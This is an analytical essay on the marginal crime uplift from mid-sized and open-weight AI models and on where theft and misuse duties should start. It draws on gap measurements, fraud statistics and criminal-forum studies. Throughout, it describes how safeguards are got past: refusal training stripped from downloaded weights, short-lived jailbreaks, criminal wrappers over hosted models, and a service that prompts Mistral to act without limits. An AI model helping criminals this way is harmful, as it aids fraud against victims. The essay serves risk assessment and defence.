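# How much mid-sized AI models add to crime, and where security duties should start

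## What a mid-sized model is and what "marginal uplift" means

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, help criminals in much the same way they help everyone else, by writing fluent messages in most languages, producing working code and carrying out long tasks on a computer. Governments and AI companies have responded with security duties, which are legal or voluntary obligations to protect a model from theft or to keep criminals from using it through its provider's service. These duties apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. Regulators and developers have to decide which of the many weaker, cheaper models should also carry them.

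Criminals can already download capable models for free, so a duty to guard a model achieves little if the public can download an equally capable one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore exempts a model from its security commitment if it is weaker than one the public can download. The White House's voluntary framework instead reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and has reportedly left out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

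The cybersecurity columnist Tom Uren (2026) goes much further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. (Mythos is a line of frontier models from the American company Anthropic.) He argues that everyday hacking no longer needs a frontier model, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should put their effort into defending computer systems instead. This argument is persuasive for a model no better than what criminals can download, but much weaker for a model that is ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, treats the lag of downloadable models as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. So a lot depends on how far ahead a given model is, and which models it is compared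 with.

### Who holds the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open on this basis alone, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data or code. The paper stresses that the developer therefore cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, and by default does not see what anyone does with them.

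A leaked model is one whose weights got out without the developer's consent. The practical result is much the same as when a developer releases the weights openly. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, copies soon spread through file-sharing networks, and the restrictions on who could use it lost most of their effect.

Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, where the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts. Cloud companies that sell access to open-weight models can also monitor their customers, but a customer who objects can download the same model and run it elsewhere.

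An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. According to AISI, anyone with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards hold up well against cleverly worded requests. Analysts should therefore assume that criminals can get an uncensored version of any open-weight or leaked model.

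### Why "mid-sized" needs a date

A mid-sized model, also called a sub-frontier model, is a general-purpose model clearly weaker than the frontier, often small enough to run on one server or a single computer. The models that fit this description change quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 led the field in December 2024 with a score of about 143. Fourteen months later, in February 2026, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 35 billion parameters (another word for weights), scored about 145. The margins of error overlap, so it is safest to treat the two models as roughly equal.

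Two trends drive this. The frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024, and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed to reach any fixed level of ability is falling. Epoch AI estimates that it falls about sixfold each year, or 36-fold over two years. The price of running models is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, took roughly a quarter as many and scores 148.

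A model's size doesn't determine whether the public can get its weights. GPT-5.4 nano, a small hosted model from March 2026, outscores o1, and OpenAI keeps its weights private. Some open-weight models score close to the frontier but are far too large for a home computer. A mid-sized model can still be harmful, because the term describes only how far it trails the leading models. One that could write a convincing scam letter in 2024 can still write one even though the leading models have improved.

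### How far behind the downloadable models are

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Their estimates range from four months to about twelve, and much of the variation comes from which models and abilities they tested.

| Measurement | Models and abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months; 6 under a stricter test |
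| CAISI, April 2026 tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

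Epoch AI based its general figure on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the best open-weight model then available and looked back for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test was generous to open models, because Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the runs. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the average lag from four months to six. The longer figure fits Epoch's other numbers better, because open models trailed by 8 points on average and the frontier, rising 14 points a year, takes about seven months to gain that much.

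CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. It then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Overall, the model performed level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Its gap with GPT-5.5, a newer frontier model, varied widely between tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

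That pattern is general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because developers of open models train, deliberately or not, towards tests they can see. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly and closed-model developers have had some exposure to a few of the "private" questions. But the work criminals want done doesn't closely resemble any public test, so I'd put more weight on the private figures than on the public ones.

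AISI measures cyber ability separately, with 70 short hacking exercises that each model attempts five times and with longer simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the exercises and just under seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. The narrowing may not last. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Epoch's October figure for GLM-5.3, based on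 an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, puts the gap back at six to seven months.

All of these figures give the age of the frontier model that today's best open model has matched. Someone deciding whether to guard a new model needs to know how long open models will take to match that one, which nobody can observe in advance. The past gap is a reasonable guess at the future one as long as the pace of progress stays steady, but a poor guess just after a jump.

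The consumer-hardware figure matters most for a lone criminal who wants no provider watching. Epoch AI calculated that a top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can hold a compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters. It then fitted trend lines to the scores of the best models under that limit and of frontier models. The average lag was between six and seven and a half months on three measures and 12.4 months on the fourth, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Small models tend to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so Epoch suspects that the lag in real use is somewhat longer. The estimate is also old by the standards of the field, but Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model, which fits under the limit, offers a rough check. Its score in February 2026 was about the same as that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index in March 2025, a lag of eleven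 months. Compression and the extra memory needed for long documents would probably make the lag a little longer for a home user.

### Uplift and marginal uplift

Uplift is how much using a model improves a criminal's success, speed, scale or cost. Marginal uplift is the improvement over a baseline, which is what the criminal would use if that model did not exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud gang gets two replies per thousand messages when it writes them by hand, six with a free downloaded model, and seven with the hosted model under review. The hosted model adds five replies compared with handwriting, but its marginal uplift is one, because the gang would otherwise use the free model. Reports of AI-assisted crime nearly always describe something like the first figure, the gain over working without AI.

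The approach comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed it for decisions about publishing weights. They define marginal risk as the extra risk from intentional misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

1. Name the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency are different cases.
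2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Scam emails, for instance, long predate them.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. Spam filters catch many scam emails whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, over and above what the second and third steps have established.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including by using AI themselves.
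6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

The group then checked seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons. Six were incomplete. The studies of targeted scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence at the fourth step, which matters most to the argument. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made things worse. They also think these gaps explain why the debate had made no progress. For example, one group of researchers showed that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another replied that the internet already does, but the two were addressing different steps. Experiments since then, including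 British tests on fraud, have begun to supply the missing evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. The risk seemed considerable to them for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts do what had taken skill, and defences looked weak. The judgment on software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so that judgment needs redoing, though the method is still sound.

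The framework's designers acknowledge that it cannot reveal threats nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits. A finding of some marginal risk therefore does not settle what to do.

### Theft duties and misuse duties

The phrase "security duty" covers two obligations that should be treated separately. A theft duty requires a developer to protect the weights, for example by limiting which employees and machines can reach them. A misuse duty requires the provider of a hosted model to stop criminals from using the service, by monitoring requests, refusing some of them and banning accounts. If someone steals the weights, both duties fail, because monitoring and bans work only while the provider controls access. After releasing a model, an open-weight developer no longer has weights to protect from theft and can carry out little of the misuse duty.

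The gap figures are close to direct evidence of how much a criminal gains by stealing a model. Stealing a model weaker than the best open-weight one gains the thief very little, since a better one is already free. If the stolen model is seven months ahead, the thief gains a real advantage that lasts roughly until open models catch up.

The same figures are much weaker evidence about misuse. A criminal may keep using a hosted model that is no better than a downloadable one because it needs no hardware or setup, so the regulator has to know which models criminals use and what they would do if a provider cut them off. Price is unlikely to keep them on hosted models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's hosted Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

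Providers also miss a lot. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the same man could now do this with a model on his own computer. If so, stricter monitoring of those two services would mostly have moved him elsewhere, though it might have slowed him down. Monitoring aside, a provider's account records can lead investigators to a suspect, and no provider holds such records for a model run on a private machine. A regulator could therefore reasonably require abuse monitoring for mid-sized hosted models, but only ordinary commercial security for their weights.

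## Deciding what to compare the model with

An assessor can compare the model with at least four baselines: web search and ready-made criminal kits, human labour, an open-weight model already on the criminal's computer, and a stronger hosted model reached through a bought or stolen account. The same model can look dangerous compared with one of these and useless to a criminal compared with another.

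### One translation, four baselines

In this example, a gang has a scam message in English and wants it in Polish, with nothing else about the fraud changed. The model under review is a mid-sized hosted model that translates the message in a minute for a few cents. A Polish reader would accept 95 of every 100 of its sentences as natural. All figures here and in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Natural sentences per 100 | Cost and time | Uplift from the model under review |
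|---|---|---|---|
| Free translation website | 80 | Nothing; a minute | 15 more natural sentences |
| Human translator | 99 | $40; a day | 4 fewer natural sentences, but saves $40 and a day |
| Downloaded open-weight model | 94 | A few cents; a minute | 1 more natural sentence |
| Stronger hosted model, bought account | 97 | $10; a minute | 2 fewer natural sentences, but saves $10 |

Free translation websites are more than a decade older than ChatGPT, so the gain of 15 sentences is measured against a familiar tool. Criminals can also buy kits that bundle ready-written messages with fake web pages and instructions. If a kit already includes a good Polish version, the model adds nothing to this message. The model would still help with a message that nobody sells yet, so kits are a stronger baseline for common scams than for unusual ones.

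Compared with a human translator, the model's only uplift is saving money and time. Forty dollars is a trivial cost for one message sent to 100,000 people, but a gang that wants a separate conversation with each victim would pay it many times. The savings also depend on wages. Gangs in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labour of trafficked people, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and a gang that pays its workers almost nothing saves less by replacing them.

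The uplift nearly disappears when the baseline is a downloaded open-weight model. These models lag the frontier by several months, but they have translated ordinary messages well for some time, so the lag hardly matters here. It would matter for a long attack on a company network, where an older model completes fewer steps. This baseline is also the most durable, because a model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.

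A mid-sized model gives little marginal uplift to a criminal who already has access to a frontier model. But providers can close accounts, so that access depends on how well they police misuse. If each provider uses its rivals' lax checks as a reason not to tighten its own, none of them will, although together they could remove most of this access. An assessor should therefore compare the mid-sized model with stronger hosted models only at the price and reliability that criminals actually get.

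The right baseline depends on the type of criminal, so the assessor has to specify that first. For a gang with some technical help and a decent graphics card, the baseline is usually a downloaded model. For a lone beginner with a phone, it is more likely a search engine or another free chatbot. When the type of criminal is uncertain, it helps to report the uplift against both the strongest and the weakest plausible baselines, and to say which criminals each one applies to.

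### The market before chatbots

Translation is a small part of a fraud, and criminals could hire help with most of the other parts long before chatbots. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how this market developed. In the 1980s, a few skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. In the 1990s, larger communities formed, and beginners ran other people's tools without understanding them. Sellers then found that buyers needed a lot of help, and that renting out working tools with support included made more money. This arrangement is called cybercrime-as-a-service.

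Specialists now supply each stage. Some break into company networks and sell the access, while others rent out botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a summary of a 2025 threat assessment by the EU's police agency, describes how criminals sell, resell and repackage stolen logins. Launderers recruit money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their bank accounts. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025 (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026).

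Buyers in such a market didn't need coding skill, so it was seldom the bottleneck. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difficulty to dull logistics: administration, customer management, and cashing out while banks and police try to prevent it.

In 2025 the FBI traced two payments to the same fraudulent account. In March a senior citizen in Missouri who was buying a property sent more than $1.3 million after an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale. The FBI's recovery team got the account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment and the sending bank recalled it. Both deceptions had persuaded the victim to pay and then failed at the bank, so a better-written email would not have changed the outcome.

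An assessor who compares a model's code with what a novice could write alone will find a large uplift, but without the model the novice would rent a finished tool. In the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, low-skilled members found AI coding help of little use compared with ready-made scripts. A model that could run the logistics of a crime would be more worrying. The researchers call the extreme case the Stand-Alone Complex, in which one person buys a package that automates work now split among several specialists.

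### What the loss figures count

A large uplift should eventually show up in the amount stolen. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of those losses, and business email compromise, in which a fraudster tricks a company into paying the wrong account, accounted for $3.0 billion.

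The centre also reported 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. It had not used that label in the two previous years. The AI-related share varies a lot by type of crime.

| Crime type, 2025 | All complaints | Share with AI label | All losses | Share with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
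| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 0.4% | $216 million | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 0.4% | $32 million | 0% |

The label applies when a complaint mentions AI. Someone who loses money in a fake fund that advertises an "AI trading robot" could therefore count even if the fraudsters used no AI, while a victim who never suspects that a machine wrote the message that fooled them would not. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. The label covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as text, and it doesn't identify the model, so nobody can tell from the $893 million figure how much mid-sized language models contributed.

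INTERPOL (2026) reported that AI was linked to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. The gap between that figure and the FBI's 2 percent is probably due more to what each agency counts as a link than to any difference between the criminals.

UK Finance put total losses to payment fraud in Britain at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4 percent, across 4.06 million cases. Losses to unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell 5 percent to £703 million. Losses to authorised fraud, in which the victim makes the payment, rose 19 percent to £576 million. UK Finance sorts authorised fraud into eight types of scam, none of them defined by the use of AI.

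Surveys also count crimes that victims never report. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11 percent more than the year before. Computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, rose 23 percent to 817,000 incidents but remained 54 percent below its level in the year to March 2017. The survey covers households, so it leaves out attacks on companies.

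ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts the European Union's losses to cyber-enabled fraud at $64.1 billion in 2025. The article reports on Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), which ranks fraud schemes as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. The EU figure is three times the FBI's total, but the FBI counts only losses that people report to it, so we can't tell from these totals whether the EU or the United States loses more.

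### Why a rising total doesn't measure uplift

None of these figures shows how much criminals would have stolen without AI, because criminals and defenders both change their methods and the totals reflect only the combined result.

In Britain, losses to invoice scams and to impersonation of banks, police and others fell in 2025 to their lowest since 2020, and losses to "CEO fraud", in which the criminal poses as a company's boss, fell to their lowest since 2021. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams all reached record highs, and together they rose 35 percent to £437 million. A model that writes convincing messages should help criminals with both groups of scams. UK Finance attributes the split partly to defences. Banks can check a payee's name and show a warning when a criminal tries to divert a payment, but a customer who believes in a fake investment tends to ignore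 the warning. Total losses can therefore fall despite real uplift from models if defences improve faster, or rise because criminals move to wherever defences are weakest.

Banks log a loss when they confirm the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded. Some of the record losses of 2025 must therefore come from scams that began before today's models existed.

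### Capability scores without costs

Analysts who distrust loss figures often turn to test scores. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that these scores also mislead. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and harm. A benchmark score only identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency.

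Whether criminals adopt a tool also depends on how much it cuts their costs, how many more victims it lets them target at once, how much skill it takes to use and whether it helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or lets people attack who couldn't before.

The two researchers, from the networking company Cisco, tested the argument on AI assistants that answer an intruder's technical questions. They wrote 100 of these questions in neutral wording, based on a standard industry catalogue of attackers' methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93 percent of the requests and was correct in 55 percent of cases. The figures were 99 and 52 percent for GPT-4, and 90 and 33 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Compliance fell to between 64 and 81 percent when the wording revealed the malicious purpose. It was between 8 and 34 percent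 on an older test of blatantly criminal requests, so that test made the models look much safer than they were in ordinary use.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate despite those scores, because an assistant of this kind saved some time but didn't cut costs much, multiply the number of targets or let a complete beginner carry out an attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's "moderate" judgement rests on argument. They recommend comparing models with unaided people and existing tools, but their own test had no such comparison, so a score of about 50 percent measures ability and not uplift. The models they tested are also old, and today's best open-weight models are far ahead of GPT-4. They wrote that they might worry more if an open-weight model without safety training became much more accurate. They also thought that automating the work after a break-in would raise the risk. GLM-5.2's results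 in AISI's simulated attacks suggest that the "moderate" judgement should be reconsidered.

Their advice to count costs has held up better. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both can do. In one example, AI fixed a software library using less than $2 of computing, while the same job took a skilled programmer more than two hours. Compared with human labour, that is a large uplift, even if the programmer's work is just as good.

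### Phishing before and after

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence from actual crime concerns phishing, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. If the difficulty of writing messages had been limiting phishing, it should have surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a steady increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to Freenom closing its free web address programme. Free addresses therefore seem to have mattered more to phishers than well-written messages.

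Other explanations are possible. Criminals may have adopted the tools slowly. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers write crude messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, the gang with the Polish message might earn nothing from 15 more natural sentences.

Since then, phishing complaints to the FBI have fallen, from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, which fits the view that writing the messages was never what limited phishing. But from 2023 to 2025, reported phishing losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, and the average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to more than $1,100. More persuasive messages could produce that pattern, but so could a change in how complaints are sorted, since each complaint gets a single crime type and a fraud that began with a phishing message may be counted in another category.

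Losses to business email compromise, which can succeed with one convincing email, rose only 3 percent between 2023 and 2025. Losses to investment fraud, which often needs weeks of conversation, rose 89 percent. This is roughly what we would expect if AI mainly made long conversations easier to carry on, but stronger bank checks on diverted payments would produce much the same difference.

Counting attempts may be better than counting losses, because AI that makes messages easier to write should first increase the number of messages. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-detection company BioCatch says that phishing attempts rose 140 percent in 2025, in data from nine British financial institutions. BioCatch sells protection against fraud and gives no figure for AI's share. Still, a rise that large fits slow adoption of AI somewhat better than AI making no difference to phishing.

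### When the baseline keeps rising

The more common mistake is choosing a baseline that is too weak. An assessor who compared the Polish translation with the work of a gang that had no translation tool would credit the model with all 95 natural sentences, although it produced only 15 more than a free website and one more than a downloaded model. Experiments that give one group a chatbot and the other nothing have the same flaw if real criminals would have had a search engine, a kit or a hired specialist.

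Updating the baseline after every release causes a subtler error. In the earlier invented example, a free downloaded model raised the fraud gang's replies from two per thousand messages to six. Suppose that increase came instead from eight successive open-weight models, each adding half a reply per thousand messages to the best one before it. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would find a marginal uplift of half a reply every time and might reasonably allow all eight, even though together they would triple the gang's replies.

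Open-weight releases make this worse, because each one permanently raises the baseline and weakens the case for guarding the next model. The exemption in the EU's code of practice similarly covers more closed models as downloadable ones improve. That approach makes sense for deciding how to protect models against theft, but it leaves the total effect on crime unmeasured.

Assessors can avoid the error by keeping two baselines, a moving one made up of the best tools criminals can get today and a fixed one set at a chosen date, such as the month before ChatGPT appeared. The fixed baseline shows how far things have shifted since that date. It gets harder to maintain, because testers have to recreate old tools and criminals change their other methods, but it is worth keeping because the two baselines can support different remedies. If uplift is large against the fixed baseline and tiny against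 the moving one, money spent on faster payment freezes will probably do more good than securing one more model, since the gang would still get the six replies it already gets.

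## Reading the evidence on what criminals use

Security companies, AI providers and academics publish reports on what attackers do, known as threat intelligence. These reports draw on forum posts, leaked tools, investigations of break-ins and providers' logs. An assessor needs them to check that the chosen baseline matches what criminals use. In 2026, academics who read criminal forums found plenty of excitement but modest gains, while several security companies described a large, fast-growing market. Some of this disagreement is factual, but much of it comes from counting different things.

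### What forum members say about AI

The most thorough account comes from Hughes and colleagues, who also traced the growth of cybercrime-as-a-service. They searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has gathered from criminal forums and chat channels. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "generative", and kept threads started since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

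Two researchers read 3,202 of the threads closely. About 600 came from random draws, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. An open-weight language model, running on the team's own computers, picked the other 2,600 because they seemed to be about coding with AI. About one in five of its picks were irrelevant, and it was almost always wrong when it tried to judge whether a thread described someone overcoming a barrier or changing how they worked. Its picks also made coding far more prominent than it was on the forums as a whole. This makes the main finding more persuasive, because if chatbots had been turning beginners into capable hackers, the researchers should have seen it in threads about coding with AI.

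Beginners asked for free access to criminal chatbots and speculated about what AI would do to hacking, but hardly anyone described using AI to learn a skill or build a working tool. More experienced members told them that someone who can't read code can't tell which part of it the model got wrong. Beginners could also use ready-made scripts instead. Hughes and colleagues add that many newcomers join as much for company and status as for knowledge, and that a chatbot offers neither company nor status.

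People who could already program did better. They used models to look up errors and write routine code, often for a legitimate job or a hobby, and spent some of the time they saved checking the results. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using a model to discover a new software flaw.

Criminals took up AI most readily in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume. They filled websites with generated text to collect advertising money, sold generated e-books, and ran fake social media accounts and some romance scams. These schemes still took a lot of manual work, and many brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Owners of these websites also complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers said they were losing victims to companion chatbots.

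Safeguards seemed to matter more than the researchers had expected. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Many turned to downloaded models, which they found slower and worse, with heavy hardware requirements. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and delay to hold back large-scale use by beginners, but don't stop a determined person. People also pay for sexual images that mainstream models refuse to make, which suggests the same, since they would hardly pay for something they could easily get free. The researchers openly criticise the AI industry, so a finding that favours its safety work deserves some extra weight.

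In a smaller study that Hughes and colleagues discuss, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette analysed 160 threads collected by security companies and also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal AI.

### What changed after January 2026

AI coding tools improved sharply around the turn of the year, so the Cambridge team collected a separate sample running to 10 July 2026. The sample added about 77,000 threads in seven months, roughly four times the earlier monthly rate, although changes in what the centre collected could explain part of the rise. This brought the total to 175,290 threads, and the team read a further 575.

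By then, forum members had taken up Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They mostly used it for the ordinary software an illegal business needs, such as websites and administration. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Complaints about unmaintainable AI-written code became much more common, as did scams in which sellers took money for access to Claude they didn't have.

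A typical poster now announced a finished AI-built project and then complained that nobody would pay for it. Freelance programmers on the forums reported falling prices and less work. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new shared baseline that gives no one an advantage over rivals. That is probably true of the sellers, but falling prices help buyers, so some of the uplift may have gone to customers who never used a model or posted about one.

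### WormGPT and its successors

The criminal chatbots had a much bigger reputation than their record justified. WormGPT appeared on hacking forums in mid-2023 as a chatbot without safeguards, and the press treated it as a sign of things to come. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the volunteer research group EleutherAI had published in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023 after heavy attention from the media and police, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). In the Cambridge data, fewer than 25 threads mentioned it at any one time.

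Hughes and colleagues paraphrase a forum post from people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot. The researchers withhold the product's name, but it ran on GPT-J and its description fits WormGPT. The posters said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, that anyone could download the same model, and that a person who got past ChatGPT's safeguards would do as well or better. Compared with either alternative, the chatbot's marginal uplift was close to nil. Sellers seldom play down their own product, which lends the post some credibility, but people who fear arrest have a reason to do so.

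The original WormGPT is gone, but newer services use its name. Rapid7 found that these services share no code with the original, and that many pass the customer's request to a commercial model such as xAI's Grok or to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The security industry calls such services wrappers. The same has happened with FraudGPT, which fraudsters have used since 2023 to draft scam messages and scripts.

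The best-documented case is Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, purpose-built AI running on their own machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google then disabled the accounts behind it. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* examined the websites of four such services, including Xanthorox and a WormGPT, and found legitimate companies supplying the hosting, payments or models for all of them. It sorts most criminal AI into wrappers around existing models, resellers who mark up the price of a legitimate service, and frauds that take the money and vanish. Very few criminals train their own model.

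A leak has since shown how one of these businesses worked. Kommersant, in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), reported that analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and at ITMO University had examined the source code of a "hacker AI". The service ran an open Mistral model instructed to play an AI without limits. It lacked the features it advertised, and it answered by summarising public articles on security. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid.

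*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found a subscription service, Luciferus, that could generate malicious software. This shows that the service works to some degree, but not that it provides uplift, because a buyer could have downloaded an uncensored model for free.

For a regulator, it matters whether a wrapper runs on a hosted model or a downloadable one. Google could shut down the accounts behind Xanthorox because Gemini is hosted, so Google could comply with a duty to police misuse. Mistral couldn't have done the same to the Russian service, which ran a model that anyone can download.

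### Counting uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues tried to count the uncensored models available. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held about 700,000 models by June 2024, too many to test one by one. But people usually make new models from old ones and say which they used, so the researchers mapped 17,104 models and the datasets behind them. They marked 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored and trained a program to work out from the connections which others were likely to be. For example, a model trained further on a collection of harmful answers would probably give harmful answers too.

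The program identified 11,598 uncensored models. The team tested a random 84 of them, and all were uncensored. This result suggests that the error rate is very likely below about 3.5 percent, which would mean at most some 400 wrong entries in the list. The count is therefore sound by its own definition, but that definition is broad. Lin and colleagues include any model that lacks proper safeguards, even if nobody ever removed any. Their most popular entry, with more than 19 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, a general-purpose base model that Mistral published without moderation and that ordinary developers use worldwide. Twenty-five entries have passed a million downloads each, but these download counts are very weak evidence of criminal use.

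There is much less evidence of criminal use among the applications built on uncensored models. The researchers found 52 websites running on these models in seven directories of AI tools, another 229 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 32 listings on three underground forums. Most of these applications offered uncensored chat or erotic role-play, and a smaller share offered hacking help or malicious code. One companion site reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month, making it a far larger business than the Russian hacking service, which had 200 customers. Forum members also shared instructions for building a cheap substitute for WormGPT, so a patient newcomer didn't need to buy it.

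In July 2026, ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders had labelled with terms such as "uncensored". These models had 22 million downloads in 30 days. Uploaders added 672 of them in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026. ThreatDown left out every model without such a label, so its smaller total doesn't mean that uncensored models have become scarcer since Lin and colleagues counted. The growth in uploads is more useful because it shows that uncensored versions of new open-weight models appear quickly and in large numbers. This supports treating the best downloadable model as available to criminals without its safeguards.

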